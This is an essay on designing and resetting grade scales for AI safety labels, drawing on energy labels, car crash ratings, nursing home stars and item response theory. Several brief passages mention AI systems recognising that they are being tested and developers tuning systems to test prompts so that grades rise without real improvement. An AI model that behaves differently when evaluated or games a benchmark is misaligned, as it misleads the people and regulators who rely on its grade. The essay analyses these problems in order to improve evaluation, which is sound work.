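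Their argument does not hold for compulsory labels. If the law makes every producer take part, coarse grades discard information without attracting more participants. Actual labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels from OECD countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades.

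Most AI safety tests are voluntary, so this model fits them better than the exam model does. But quality is fixed in this model, so it can't show whether a grading scheme would lead developers to make safer systems. Each producer also has only one product, whereas an AI company can submit its safest system and let buyers assume that the others are similar. Finally, the model depends on buyers noticing a missing grade and treating it as a sign of lower quality. If few do, a developer loses very little by refusing to be graded.

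Harbaugh and Rasmusen compare coarse grades with exact ones and don't consider grades that depend on rivals, but their reasoning suggests another drawback of relative grades. A developer can estimate its absolute grade by running a practice test, whereas its relative grade depends on results it hasn't seen and can fall later. That risk would probably deter some developers of middling systems from taking part. If only the better systems then took part, a relative E could go to a system safer than most ungraded ones.

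### Stars that lost their meaning

A scale can look absolute without a fixed standard behind it. In the online labour market where Filippas and colleagues measured rating inflation, the meaning of four stars depended on the ratings other freelancers were getting, because nothing tied it to a particular quality of work. As five stars became normal, a four hurt a freelancer's prospects more, so employers became more reluctant to give one, and the average rose again.

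The platform had also asked employers for a private rating, so Filippas and colleagues could test this explanation. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave that freelancer four stars or more. Over the same months, private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose.

After ten months, the platform began showing future employers an average of each freelancer's private ratings. Those ratings immediately started rising, although the tone of employers' written comments hardly changed. Freelancers generally couldn't tell who had given which rating, so employers' reluctance to hurt them is a more likely cause than fear of retaliation. Ratings also rose in all four other marketplaces for which Filippas and colleagues obtained data, but they couldn't separate inflation from better service there.

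University grades have drifted in a similar way. *Strategic Evaluation* (2023) cites a study of 200 American institutions in which As rose from 15% of all letter grades in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Students and colleges benefit from high grades, but employers and the wider public may not. *Degrading the Grade* describes a model in which lenient grading can also attract more students to a course. A certifier that depends on fees from AI developers could have a similar reason to grade leniently.

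Better wording can slow the drift. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) reports a 90-day randomised trial on the same labour market in summer 2018. The platform added one private question to the form that clients fill in after a job, and the researchers analysed answers from more than 58,000 clients. Some clients rated the freelancer from 0 to 5. Others chose from a list of descriptions, such as one running from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!", or compared the freelancer with others they had hired.

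On the numerical scale, 80.6% of ratings were the maximum, compared with at most 35.8% on the worded scales. The worded ratings were also more informative. Clients who called someone the best freelancer they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as average to rehire that person during the trial, while clients who gave a 5 were 1.18 times as likely.

Garg and Johari saw no clear inflation over the 90 days, whereas average ratings on the platform's original system rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 stars in its first three months. But clients who gave many ratings became more generous, by up to a full point after 100 ratings. The question was also private, and the earlier study suggests that answers might have inflated faster if they had affected freelancers' work.

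Asking raters for a comparison didn't produce a truly relative grade. They rated more than 80% of freelancers "above average" or better, which is hard to take literally. Raters tend to give many good grades when there is no limit, so someone has to calculate a relative grade from the results.

AI labels that rely on human judgement, such as those from expert panels or assessors' questionnaires, are more prone to this drift than automated tests. Their owners would do better to define each grade by something another assessor could check, such as "an outside team has tested the safeguards and published the results", than by words like "strong" or "adequate".

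### Fewer failures per use, more failures in total

How much harm from an AI system is acceptable doesn't depend on how much harm its competitors cause. A person harmed by a chatbot's answer is no better off if every rival would have given the same answer. A relative grade can be enough for a refrigerator, because a buyer can reasonably settle for the most efficient one in the shop.

Some developers' own policies have nevertheless included a relative standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found "marginal risk" clauses in the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Anthropic's clause, the company might lower its own requirements if another developer had reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, since the extra risk from Anthropic "would be small".

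There is a serious argument for such a clause, since one company's safeguards prevent little harm if anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's system that lacks them. But if every developer reasoned this way, all their safeguards would fall to the level of the least careful developer's. Relative grades would barely show the decline, because everyone's safeguards would weaken together.

Fixed standards have a limitation too, because a grade reflects only the violation rate, while the expected number of unsafe responses is that rate multiplied by the number of uses. In the example below, "uses" means requests like those in the test.

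| | Uses | Violation rate | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| After | 20 million | 0.1% | 20,000 |

The system has become ten times safer per use, yet it gives twice as many unsafe responses. To keep the total at 10,000, its rate would have to fall to 0.05%. On the invented scale it has an A in both rows, so the label gives its developer no reason to lower the rate further. The scale's owner might therefore need to tighten the standard even if few systems have the top grade and no developer is competing for it.

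Whether the owner should do so depends on who bears the harm. Someone deciding whether to use the system cares about the risk per use, which has fallen. Twenty times as many uses also bring more benefits, and society often accepts more total harm from something that has become more useful. This defence is weaker when the harm falls on other people, such as someone defamed by a chatbot or attacked with its help. They may get none of the benefit, and the total harm matters to them rather than the risk per use. A cap on total harm is therefore easier to justify for weapons or violent crime than for bad advice to the user.

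Yu and colleagues show that chatbots with similar failure rates can differ greatly in the total harm they are estimated to cause. They tested how well chatbots responded to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios, including suicide attempts that led to injury. In those scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below a "good" standard of response 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers used it. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a lower rate, 9.7%, but its estimated harm was still seven times that of Claude Sonnet 5. These are rough estimates based on assumed usage.

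Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a worse grade for being popular would be strange, since a teenager choosing between it and Claude Sonnet 5 would face the same measured chance of a poor answer. The owner can better account for growth in use when setting the grade boundaries for the whole market. A regulator deciding which system to investigate first, however, should look at the total number of poor answers each one gives.

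The owner also needs to allow for harm that the test misses. Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower limit on the real risk and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. If the owner considered a failure rate of 0.1% acceptable and chose a fivefold margin, the boundary would be 0.02%.

A boundary that strict needs a very large test. A system that gave no unsafe responses to 12,000 independent prompts could still have a true unsafe-response rate of up to about 0.025%, at 95% confidence, so even a perfect result would not show that the system met the standard.

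### Fixed floors and frozen comparisons

A label can combine the two approaches by setting a fixed floor and ranking only the systems that pass it. If the floor were a 6% violation rate, Systems Y and Z would get no grade in year 1, and the label would rank the other three. In year 2 all five would pass, and the ranking would still separate them. If the years were reversed, Y and Z would lose their grades, so buyers would see that something had gone wrong. But they wouldn't see that V, W and X had also got worse unless the label printed the violation rates.

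Reports should state whether a system meets the fixed standard separately from how it ranks against competitors, as in "meets the standard, fourth of five." This is less elegant than a single letter but much harder to misread. If one letter covered both, a fall from B to D could mean that the system had nearly failed the standard or only that its competitors had improved.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) scores AI systems from 0 to 4 on several dimensions and sets a fixed floor for safety. A system that takes unsafe actions in 20% or more of cases automatically gets a 0 for safety and a warning that it is unsuitable for deployment under the tested conditions, regardless of its other results. A fixed floor protects buyers only if it is set at a defensible level, and this one is lenient, since a system that acted unsafely in 19% of cases would escape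 the automatic 0.

AILuminate is a hybrid of the opposite kind, with a fixed requirement for its top grade and relative grades below. In the related jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues take the reference rate from a test without jailbreaks and use it to grade systems under attack. If jailbreaks work equally well on every system, all the violation rates rise against an unchanged reference, and every grade can fall. If the researchers had measured the reference again under attack, the grades could have hidden this shared weakness. Freezing the reference therefore removes the worst fault of relative grading, at least until someone updates the reference.

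The European Union has chosen a similar compromise for buildings. Its Directive (EU) 2024/1275 required energy certificates to use a closed A-to-G scale by 29 May 2026, although countries that had rescaled theirs between January 2019 and May 2024 may wait until the end of 2029. An A means a zero-emission building, regardless of how other buildings perform. A G goes to "the very worst-performing buildings in the national building stock" when the scale is introduced. Each country must spread the remaining grades appropriately in between.

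Each country sets the boundary for G relative to its own building stock, and the boundary then stays fixed. A house doesn't drop to a G because its neighbours have insulated theirs, and there may eventually be no G buildings left as owners renovate. If officials recalculated the boundary every year, some buildings would always be in G, however good they were. However, national building stocks differ, so a building graded G in one country might get a better grade in another. Few people choose between houses in two countries, but companies sell AI systems worldwide, so national reference points would work badly for an AI label.

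The directive also lets countries add an A+, seven years after the EU's 2017 law abolished plus grades for appliances. To earn it, a building must meet an energy demand limit at least 20% below the zero-emission limit and generate more renewable energy on site in a year than it uses. The certificate must also show energy use per square metre beside reference values such as the legal minimum, so an owner can check the figures the grade is based on.

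The EU uses a relative cut-off as a legal floor for offices, shops and other non-residential buildings. According to EUbusiness, minimum standards are meant to get the worst-performing 16% renovated by 2030 and the worst 26% by 2033. This keeps the amount of work manageable, but a building outside the worst 16% isn't necessarily good enough. The compromise makes sense for buildings because they last for decades and can't be replaced quickly. A developer can update or withdraw an AI system within days, so the owner of an AI label has much less reason to define "safe enough" relative to the systems currently on the market.

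## When should a grading scale be reset?

An AI safety label should reset its scale on dates announced in advance, probably every one to two years, and skip a reset if the top grades aren't crowded. That interval depends on a guess that violation rates halve about once a year. If they do, a typical grade lasts about 19 months, and a scale meant to last ten years would need a top grade too strict to test. Ratings for cars, appliances, nursing homes and AI models already have reset rules, but none has worked quite as planned. Resets would cost AI developers less than they cost manufacturers, but contracts and laws that mention a grade would need careful wording.

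### How long a grade lasts

Headroom, the improvement still possible before products fill the top grade, depends on how fast products improve and how wide the grades are. Suppose a developer's violation rate starts at r₀ and halves every h months. After t months it is

r = r₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose also that a grade's upper boundary is w times its lower one. A developer that has just entered the grade will leave it when its rate has fallen by a factor of w, which takes

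t = h × log₂(w)

On the invented A-to-E scale, a B runs from 3% down to 1%, so w is 3. If h is 12 months, the grade lasts 12 × log₂ 3, or about 19 months. To last ten years, the grade would have to span a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

| Rates halve every | A factor of 3 lasts | A factor of 10 lasts | Factor needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.5 months | 20 months | About 1 million |
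| 12 months | 19 months | 40 months | 1,024 |
| 24 months | 38 months | 80 months | 32 |

The 12-month value for h, the halving time, is an assumption. Good data on h are hard to find because they require several years of results from the same prompts and judge. In Gray Swan's cheating test, the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon is about three halvings. If the two models were released a year apart, h would be four months, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend. A label's owner could get a better estimate by running each developer's last few models through the test on the same day.

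Refrigerators show why ten years of headroom seemed reasonable to the EU. They became 30% more efficient between 1996 and 2000. If that meant they used 30% less electricity, their consumption was halving about every eight years, so a scale with ten years of headroom had to cover only about a 2.4-fold drop in consumption.

### Testing an empty top grade

If an AI label copied the EU's empty top grade and tried to keep it empty for ten years, the limit for an A would have to be so low that it would be hard to measure. The best of the ten invented systems had a violation rate of 0.8% in year 1. If rates halved every year, the label's owner would have to set the limit at 0.8% / 1,024, or about 0.0008%, to keep that system from earning an A for ten years.

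Confirming a very low violation rate takes a very large test. If a system's true violation rate is p, the probability that it passes n independent prompts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. A threshold of 0.01% takes about 30,000, and 0.001% takes about 300,000, or 25 times as many as AILuminate uses.

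Such a test would also fail many systems that deserved to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 0.0005%, half the limit, would average 1.5 failures in 300,000 prompts and would pass with none only 22% of the time. Allowing one failure would help, but the tester would then need about 474,000 prompts for the same confidence.

Running 300,000 prompts is fairly cheap, but one person writing 50 good prompts a day would need about 27 working years to produce them. An AI model could write them faster, but many would be variations on the same idea, which provide less evidence than independent prompts. Checking the judge's decisions would also be difficult. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe responses, people could recheck the 1,500 or so it flagged, but they could hardly reread the other 298,500 to look for unsafe ones it had missed.

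The EU's actual target is a little easier, since it only requires that no more than half of models reach an A within ten years. The median model in the hypothetical market had a failure rate of 5.2% in year 1, so the limit for an A would be about 0.005%. Showing that a model meets that limit would still take nearly 60,000 prompts without a failure.

Three years of headroom is much easier to test. Rates would fall by a factor of eight, so the limit for an A could be 0.1%, which takes 3,000 prompts to test. The owner of an AI label can leave the top grade empty for a few years, but then needs a rule for resetting the scale.

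The table lists five schemes that use four kinds of rule.

| Rule | Scheme | Who decides | When the scale changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published calendar | Euro NCAP's car stars | Euro NCAP | Every three years |
| Published calendar | India's appliance stars | The central government, after consulting its energy-efficiency bureau | When the current table of grades expires |
| Crowding trigger | EU energy label | The European Commission | After a review, if sales have crowded into the top grades |
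| Automatic indexing | US nursing homes' quality stars | The federal agency CMS | Every six months, if average scores have improved |
| Frequent recalibration | AI Energy Score | The project's organisers | About every six months |

### Car stars that tighten every three years

Euro NCAP crash-tests cars sold in Europe and gives them up to five stars. Its *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) defines a rating period as three years in which no test or scoring rule changes. When a new period begins, the requirements get stricter but five stars remain the maximum. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, Euro NCAP's Vision 2030 plan schedules new procedures for 2026, 2029 and 2032, so manufacturers know the dates far ahead. The detailed rules can come later. The current ones on how long a rating lasts and which versions of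 a car it covers are dated November 2025, two months before they took effect.

Each Euro NCAP car rating shows the year of the requirements it was based on. Under the protocol, a rating lasts for the rest of the three-year period in which the model was tested, plus two more periods. A model tested in early 2026 therefore keeps its rating until the end of 2034, nearly nine years, while one tested in late 2028 keeps it for about six. Euro NCAP tells consumers only that ratings last six years. Once a rating expires, newly built cars of that model become "unrated", but cars built earlier keep their stars.

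Euro NCAP also reviews each rating every 12 months. The manufacturer has to confirm that the car's hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes wouldn't affect the result much. If the manufacturer doesn't, Euro NCAP can suspend the rating. An AI label would need a similar check far more often, because developers update their systems frequently.

Until recently, the main weakness of Euro NCAP's scheme was old ratings. The Fiat Punto earned five stars for protecting adults in 2005, according to Auto Express' *Fiat Punto scores first ever zero star Euro NCAP safety rating*. Euro NCAP's *Fading Stars* reports that it was still selling well in Italy in 2017, when it became the first car to get no stars. The 2005 test was narrower and easier, so the fall doesn't mean the car had become less safe. Expiry dates limit this problem for cars rated since 2023, but they still let carmakers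 advertise an old result for as long as nine years.

Resetting the scale on a fixed schedule also doesn't stop ratings from crowding near the top between resets. Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* (2026) reports that 98% of the models tested in 2025, the last year of the old requirements, got four stars or more. Euro NCAP completed a record 108 assessments that year. Some manufacturers may have hurried to get a rating before the tests became harder, although the growing number of brands on sale could also explain the record.

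### Indian stars with an expiry date

India rates appliances from one to five stars and prints a validity period on the label. The government publishes a table of requirements for each period, so companies can see the exact thresholds and when they apply. On 1 September 2025, the Ministry of Power (2025) published the table for split air conditioners that applies from January 2028, giving manufacturers 28 months' notice. Five stars will require an efficiency ratio of at least 5.80, and one star at least 3.80.

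Each Indian star therefore represents an average improvement of only about 11%. A grade that narrow can last a few years for air conditioners, but it would last less than two months if AI violation rates halved every year.

The published dates have often moved. India had planned to tighten its star ratings for air conditioners in January 2021. *The Updated Requirements of Air Conditioners, Refrigerating Appliances and Storage Water Heaters* (Rattanakornkun, 2021) reports that the Bureau of Energy Efficiency postponed this by a year because of the pandemic's effect on manufacturers. 5M Global's *Regulatory News India* records a further extension to the end of June 2022, so the new ratings took effect 18 months late. They were due to last until the end of 2024, but the government extended them by a year, according to Legality Simplified's *Deadlines Extended For Stricter Air Conditioner Energy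 Efficiency Standards*.

The 2025 notice set the current table for split air conditioners to end a year early, in 2027, and extended the one for single-unit models to 2029. In April 2026, India's Ministry of Power (2026) postponed compulsory star ratings for induction hobs by six months, less than three months before they were due to start. A manufacturer that had redesigned its products for the original date would have spent the money too soon, while slower rivals got more time.

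Expired labels have been a problem too. *Market survey of ceiling fans and air-conditioners on e-commerce platforms* (Chunekar and Sahasrabudhe, 2024) covered 224 air-conditioner listings on two large Indian shopping sites in April 2024. About 36% showed a label that had expired in July 2022, and most of those labels gave the product one star too many. India usually allows six months to sell old stock, so these labels were well over a year past that limit. The validity dates were printed on the labels, but a shopper had to find the picture of the label, often the last in the set, and read the small print. The owner of an AI label could avoid this by having websites load the current grade automatically from the owner's server.

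### Waiting until the top fills up

One advantage of the EU's crowding trigger over a calendar is that nobody needs to know h. Sales reach the threshold early if products improve quickly and never reach it if they improve slowly, in which case the scale stays as it is. If the ten invented AI systems had all sold equally well, 30% of sales would have been in A by year 2 and 60% in A and B together, and either figure would have been enough to start a review.

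The drawback is that work on a new scale starts only after the label has begun to fail, and the Commission's lack of sales figures and slow procedure delay it further. Manufacturers do get generous notice, about two years for the 2021 grades.

An owner could keep the advantage and avoid most of the delay by preparing the next set of grade boundaries in advance. If the trigger were met, the owner would only have to put them into use.

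### Thresholds that follow the average

A fixed rule can reset a scale automatically, without a new decision each time. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs large US public health-insurance programmes, gives nursing homes a quality rating based on 15 measures of their residents' care. Under CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023), the score needed for each star rises by half of the average improvement since CMS last set the thresholds. If the average home gained 40 points, every threshold would rise by 20.

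CMS announced this policy in March 2019, after the abrupt tightening of 2015. The trade association LeadingAge explains that irregular updates had often led to bigger changes than CMS expected from regular ones, and that CMS also wanted nursing homes to have a reason to keep improving.

With the halving, homes still gain from real progress, but the top grades still fill up, though more slowly. An AI developer improving at the average pace would take twice as long to pass through a grade, so a grade spanning a factor of 3 would take 38 months instead of 19.

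The formula wouldn't work unchanged for an AI label. Between years 1 and 2, the average violation rate of the ten invented systems fell from 7.0% to 3.5%. Subtracting half of that fall, about 1.8 points, from the 1% limit for an A would give a negative number. The label's owner would have to divide the limit instead. By year 3 the average had fallen by a factor of 7.7. Half of that improvement on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 7.7. Dividing by it would lower the limit for an A from 1% to 0.36%, and four systems would qualify instead of eight.

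The policy only raises thresholds, so homes would still lose stars if care declined overall. That makes it safer than a fully relative grade. It is also gentler than AILuminate's moving reference, which would rise by the full amount that the small models behind it improve.

In practice, CMS has applied the automatic rule irregularly. It used the rule in April and October 2022, and LeadingAge lists later updates in January 2025 and July 2026. A six-month cycle since March 2019 would have allowed about 14 updates. The pandemic interrupted the policy, and afterwards homes' scores didn't improve in a way that allowed an increase. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User's Guide for July 2026 Refresh* notes that the latest increase covered the improvement from January 2025 to April 2026, well over six months.

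Nursing homes had known the formula for years but got little notice of the result. *CMS Raises the Curve on 5-Star Quality Measures in Update* (Connole, 2026) reported the new thresholds on 14 July, about two weeks before they applied. Homes could see their own new ratings on 22 July, a week before the public could (CMS, *Five-Star Rating Preview Reports*, 2026).

The July increase changed the distribution only slightly. Plante Moran's *CMS updates Five-Star QM rating thresholds in July 2026 refresh* (2026) compared the July ratings with April's. The share of homes with four or five stars for quality fell from 59.7% to 57.3%, with 970 homes dropping out of that group and 623 joining it. Some of these homes would have moved anyway because their scores had changed.

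Indexing also raises the thresholds when scores go up without any real improvement. CMS audits nursing homes for wrongly recording residents as having schizophrenia, a diagnosis that removes them from the count of residents given antipsychotic drugs. A home that fails the audit drops to one star for quality for six months. Until an audit catches them, these homes push up the average, so honest homes need higher scores to get the same rating. AI developers that tuned their systems to the test prompts would raise the thresholds for their rivals in the same way.

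### Stars recalculated twice a year

Of the ratings for AI models, the AI Energy Score is closest in format to an appliance label. It gives a model one to five stars, with more stars the less electricity its processors use on a given task. The first leaderboard, in February 2025, covered 166 models and ten tasks, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*.

The project measures each model's energy use once, on standard hardware. About every six months it adds new models and recalculates every model's stars from the stored measurements, so a model can lose a star without being retested. Each label shows the date and the measured energy, and links to the leaderboard. Developers know roughly when their models' stars may change, but they can't predict the new rating because it depends on which other models are added.

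The project's description allows two ways of calculating the stars. One divides the range of energy use into five equal bands, and the other divides the models into five equal groups. For five models that use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 watt-hours, equal groups would give each model a different number of stars. Equal bands would give the first four models five stars and the last model one star.

If each grade covers an equal range of energy use, adding a few very inefficient models could give nearly every other model five stars, even though none had become more efficient. Adding reasoning models to an existing group could have this effect. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) reported the project's finding that models using step-by-step reasoning consumed on average 100 times as much power as those without it. Putting an equal number of models in each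 grade would avoid this problem, but some models would always get one star, however efficient the whole market became.

### Revisions that take years

If violation rates halve every h months, they fall by a factor of 2^(T/h) while an owner spends T months revising a scale. With h at 12 months, violation rates at the end of a four-year revision like the EU's would be 16 times lower than when the owner studied the market at the start. A developer that released a new model every four months would release 12 during the revision.

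AI organisations can move much faster than that. MLPerf, the speed benchmark that MLCommons grew out of, times how long computers take to train a model to a set level of quality. It published its first results in December 2018, and by July 2019 it had raised the required quality for three of its tests to keep up with the state of the art (MLPerf, 2019). At h = 12, a seven-month gap means a factor of only 1.5. However, MLPerf didn't have to relabel products in shops or consult a parliament, and its members had agreed from the start to revise it often.

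A scale can also be reset more often than the test's precision allows. On a test of AILuminate's size, a measured rate of 0.1% could be off by a factor of nearly two. A six-monthly reset that kept pace with h = 12 would move a boundary from 0.1% to 0.07%, which is well within that uncertainty, so many of the changes at the top of the scale would be due to chance. After a year the boundary would have moved to 0.05%, which is about the smallest change a test of this size can support.

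This puts the shortest sensible interval between resets at around a year. A typical grade lasts 19 months, which suggests an upper limit not much longer than that. Both limits would rise or fall with h, though the lower one also depends on the size of the test. Developers also need notice of a reset. Six months would give most of them time for at least one new release, and headroom would shrink by a factor of only 1.4 in that time.

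### What frequent resets cost

Testing costs are a good reason not to reset car ratings every year. A full Euro NCAP assessment costs several hundred thousand euros and needs at least six cars, four of which the testers destroy in crashes. The issuer of an AI label with absolute grades could compare stored violation rates with the new grade boundaries at almost no cost, as long as the prompts and judges stayed the same.

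Indian manufacturers also face some paperwork, though its costs are minor compared with redesigning a product. For light commercial air conditioners, according to Legality Simplified, the renewal fee is 1,000 rupees and manufacturers must renew between six and three months before the old permission expires.

When India tightened its energy-efficiency star ratings in January 2026, five-star air conditioners became four-star ones. Business Today's *ACs, refrigerators to get costlier from January 2026; here's why* (2025) reported that prices of cooling appliances were expected to rise by 5% to 10%. The head of Blue Star, a manufacturer, said the new five-star models would be about 10% more efficient and cost about 10% more. A weaker rupee and higher copper prices were also raising appliance prices, so the reset accounts for only part of the increase.

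The manufacturer Voltas said that shops and households bought early to avoid the higher prices. Some of them will now run less efficient machines for years, which offsets part of the benefit. Something similar could happen with AI if a company's rules required an A grade and its managers signed a long contract just before the grade boundaries moved.

Frequent rescaling may be hardest on small firms. The European Union's law cites the burden on small businesses as one reason to aim for about ten years between rescalings. A start-up might need months of extra safety training to keep a grade that a large laboratory could keep with its next routine release.

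Resetting a scale can also cause problems for contracts that refer to it. The AI Energy Score offers companies a sample clause under which a "material deviation" from the disclosed score may count as a breach. If the parties took "score" to mean the star rating, a supplier could be in breach because other developers had released more efficient models. The parties could avoid this by writing the measured energy use into the contract.

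Suppose a hospital signs a three-year contract for an AI system that must keep a safety grade of A. The system has a violation rate of 0.8%, and the limit for an A is 1%. In the second year, the benchmark's owner lowers that limit to 0.35%. The supplier now fails the requirement, although its system is as safe as before. A contract that required a rate of 1% or less on a named version of the test would be unaffected, and the hospital could ask for the stricter A in its next contract.

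Euro NCAP advises company fleets to buy cars with a five-star rating no more than three years old. This works well for new purchases because the requirement gets stricter with each reset, but a company doesn't have to get rid of cars it already has.

Laws and official programmes can refer to grades too. On 16 July 2026, CMS (2026) announced a new risk-based inspection process that about 12% of nursing homes would initially qualify for. One condition, checked every quarter, is an overall rating of five stars. Less than two weeks later, the higher thresholds took effect for the quality rating, which feeds into the overall rating. As a result, 1,006 homes dropped from five stars to four for quality. Some of them could miss out on the new process partly because other homes had improved.

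Tying eligibility to a grade may be acceptable for a benefit reserved for the best homes, but it would be a poor way to set a minimum standard. The AI Energy Score suggests that lawmakers could require a minimum efficiency rating for widely used models. If a law required at least three stars and the project sorted models into five equal groups, about 40% of models would always fail. If the grades used fixed thresholds instead, each reset would tighten the law without a vote. A law that sets a safety minimum should therefore specify the maximum violation rate and the test version rather than a letter grade.

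## How can grades be compared after the test itself changes?

People can compare grades from an old test and a new one only if some systems take both tests or the tests share some questions. Either link shows how much harder the new test is, so a result on one can be used to estimate a result on the other. The research group Epoch AI links 41 tests of AI capability this way. Nobody seems to maintain a similar scale for safety, which would probably need several. The links are also unreliable because questions leak, systems recognise tests, developers retire models and judges change. A label's owner would therefore do better to retest the systems still on sale and let the other grades expire than to convert old grades.

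### When stricter boundaries sort by luck

Suppose eight systems all have a true violation rate of 0.1%, and each answers 1,000 independent prompts. On average, three of them will give no unsafe responses, three will give one, and two will give more. If the label's owner lowers the limit for an A to 0.05%, the three with no unsafe responses keep their A and the other five lose it, although all eight are equally safe. If they were retested under the new limit on a fresh set of 1,000 prompts, nearly half of the eight would gain or lose an A.

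Moving the grade boundary can't help here, because the test no longer distinguishes between the leading systems. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if the test was valid, saturation can mean the systems have solved the task. In that case, the test's owner could reasonably leave them all with an A. But if people are still being harmed in ways the prompts don't cover, the owner needs a harder test.

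Grades from a harder test can't be compared directly with the old ones. A system that gave unsafe responses to 0.1% of plain requests might give them to 5% of jailbreak attempts and drop from an A to a C. EU energy labels for washing machines had the same problem in 2021, when the test and the grade boundaries changed together.

### Linking two tests

The most direct method is to run the same systems on both tests. If systems that fail 2% of the old test fail about 12% of the new one, a new system that fails 12% of the new test is roughly as safe as they are. The test's owner needs several of these bridge systems, because any one might be unusually weak against the new prompts. Each must also fail sometimes on both tests, because a perfect score on the old test shows only that the test was too easy for that system.

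If the old systems are no longer available, the owner can reuse some old prompts in the new test. Suppose 200 of the new test's 1,000 prompts come from the old one. If older systems failed 4% of those 200 and newer ones fail 2%, the newer ones are probably safer, regardless of their results on the other 800. But 2% of 200 is only four failures, so the owner needs results from many systems or a much larger set of shared prompts.

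Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, can combine both kinds of link. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from the full record of who passed what. For a safety test, the standard formula gives the chance of a safe response as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's safety level and b is the prompt's difficulty. When θ equals b, the system responds safely half the time. The slope, a, measures how sharply the prompt separates safer systems from less safe ones.

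Suppose every prompt on an old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. An older system fails 1.8% of them, which the formula converts to a safety level of 4. The same system fails 11.9% of the prompts on a new test. If these prompts also have a slope of 1, the system's level is 2 above their difficulty, so their difficulty is 2. A newer system takes only the new test and fails 4.7% of the prompts. Its level is therefore 3 above their difficulty, or 5.

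| System | Safety level | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 4 | 1.8% (B) | 11.9% (D) |
| Newer | 5 | 0.7% (A), predicted | 4.7% (C) |

The letter grades use the invented A-to-E scale. Someone who directly compared the older system's B with the newer system's C would pick the wrong system. The link corrects this error, even though the newer system never took the old test.

The numbers on such a scale have no meaning of their own. Adding 10 to every safety level and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit.

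Item response theory also can't recover differences that a test never captured. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the formula to six safety benchmarks. On one with 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated levels ran from 1.19 to 6.06. In the paper's example, one model gave 95.7% safe responses and another gave 99.9%. That difference is already visible in the raw counts, as 43 failures against one, and the formula still couldn't distinguish two models with no failures.

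They also warn that a prompt's estimated difficulty holds only for the models they tested. A jailbreak that was hard for every model in 2024 may be easy for models that developers have since trained to resist it. An owner who links tests over many years therefore has to keep re-estimating the difficulties with current models.

### One scale for 41 capability tests

The largest working example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 38 benchmarks and 179 models. They had 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. That was enough because they kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks, so each model linked the benchmarks it had been tested on.

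The index uses the same formula, except that it treats a whole benchmark as one question and uses the average score. Ho and colleagues chose averages because results for single questions are often unavailable. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, though the answers would be the same.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows why a test's slope matters. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a machine-learning test, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A steep test like ARC-AGI separates similar models well but is useful for only a short time. A shallower test might be better for a label meant to last.

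Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which gives models from different years comparable scores. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.3, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 161.0. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3, but its uncertainty range (158.4 to 170.3) largely overlaps Fable 5's (158.2 to 169.2). A grade boundary at 161.1 would give these two models different grades by luck, as in the example of the eight equally safe systems.

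A label's owner who adopted this method would also have to accept that old values can change. Epoch AI explains that because it estimates everything together, a model's value may shift slightly when new results for other models arrive. GPT-5.1 is at 149.8 and GPT-5 Pro at 150.5, so if a grade began at 150, a small shift could change either model's letter. Ho and colleagues add that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. An owner who set the grade boundaries soon after launching a new test might have to correct them later.

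A high position on a joint scale does not show that a model is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Why safety may need several scales

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes another index, for hacking, that combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well AI can build attacks on software. A higher value means a more dangerous capability, so this index can't serve as a safety grade.

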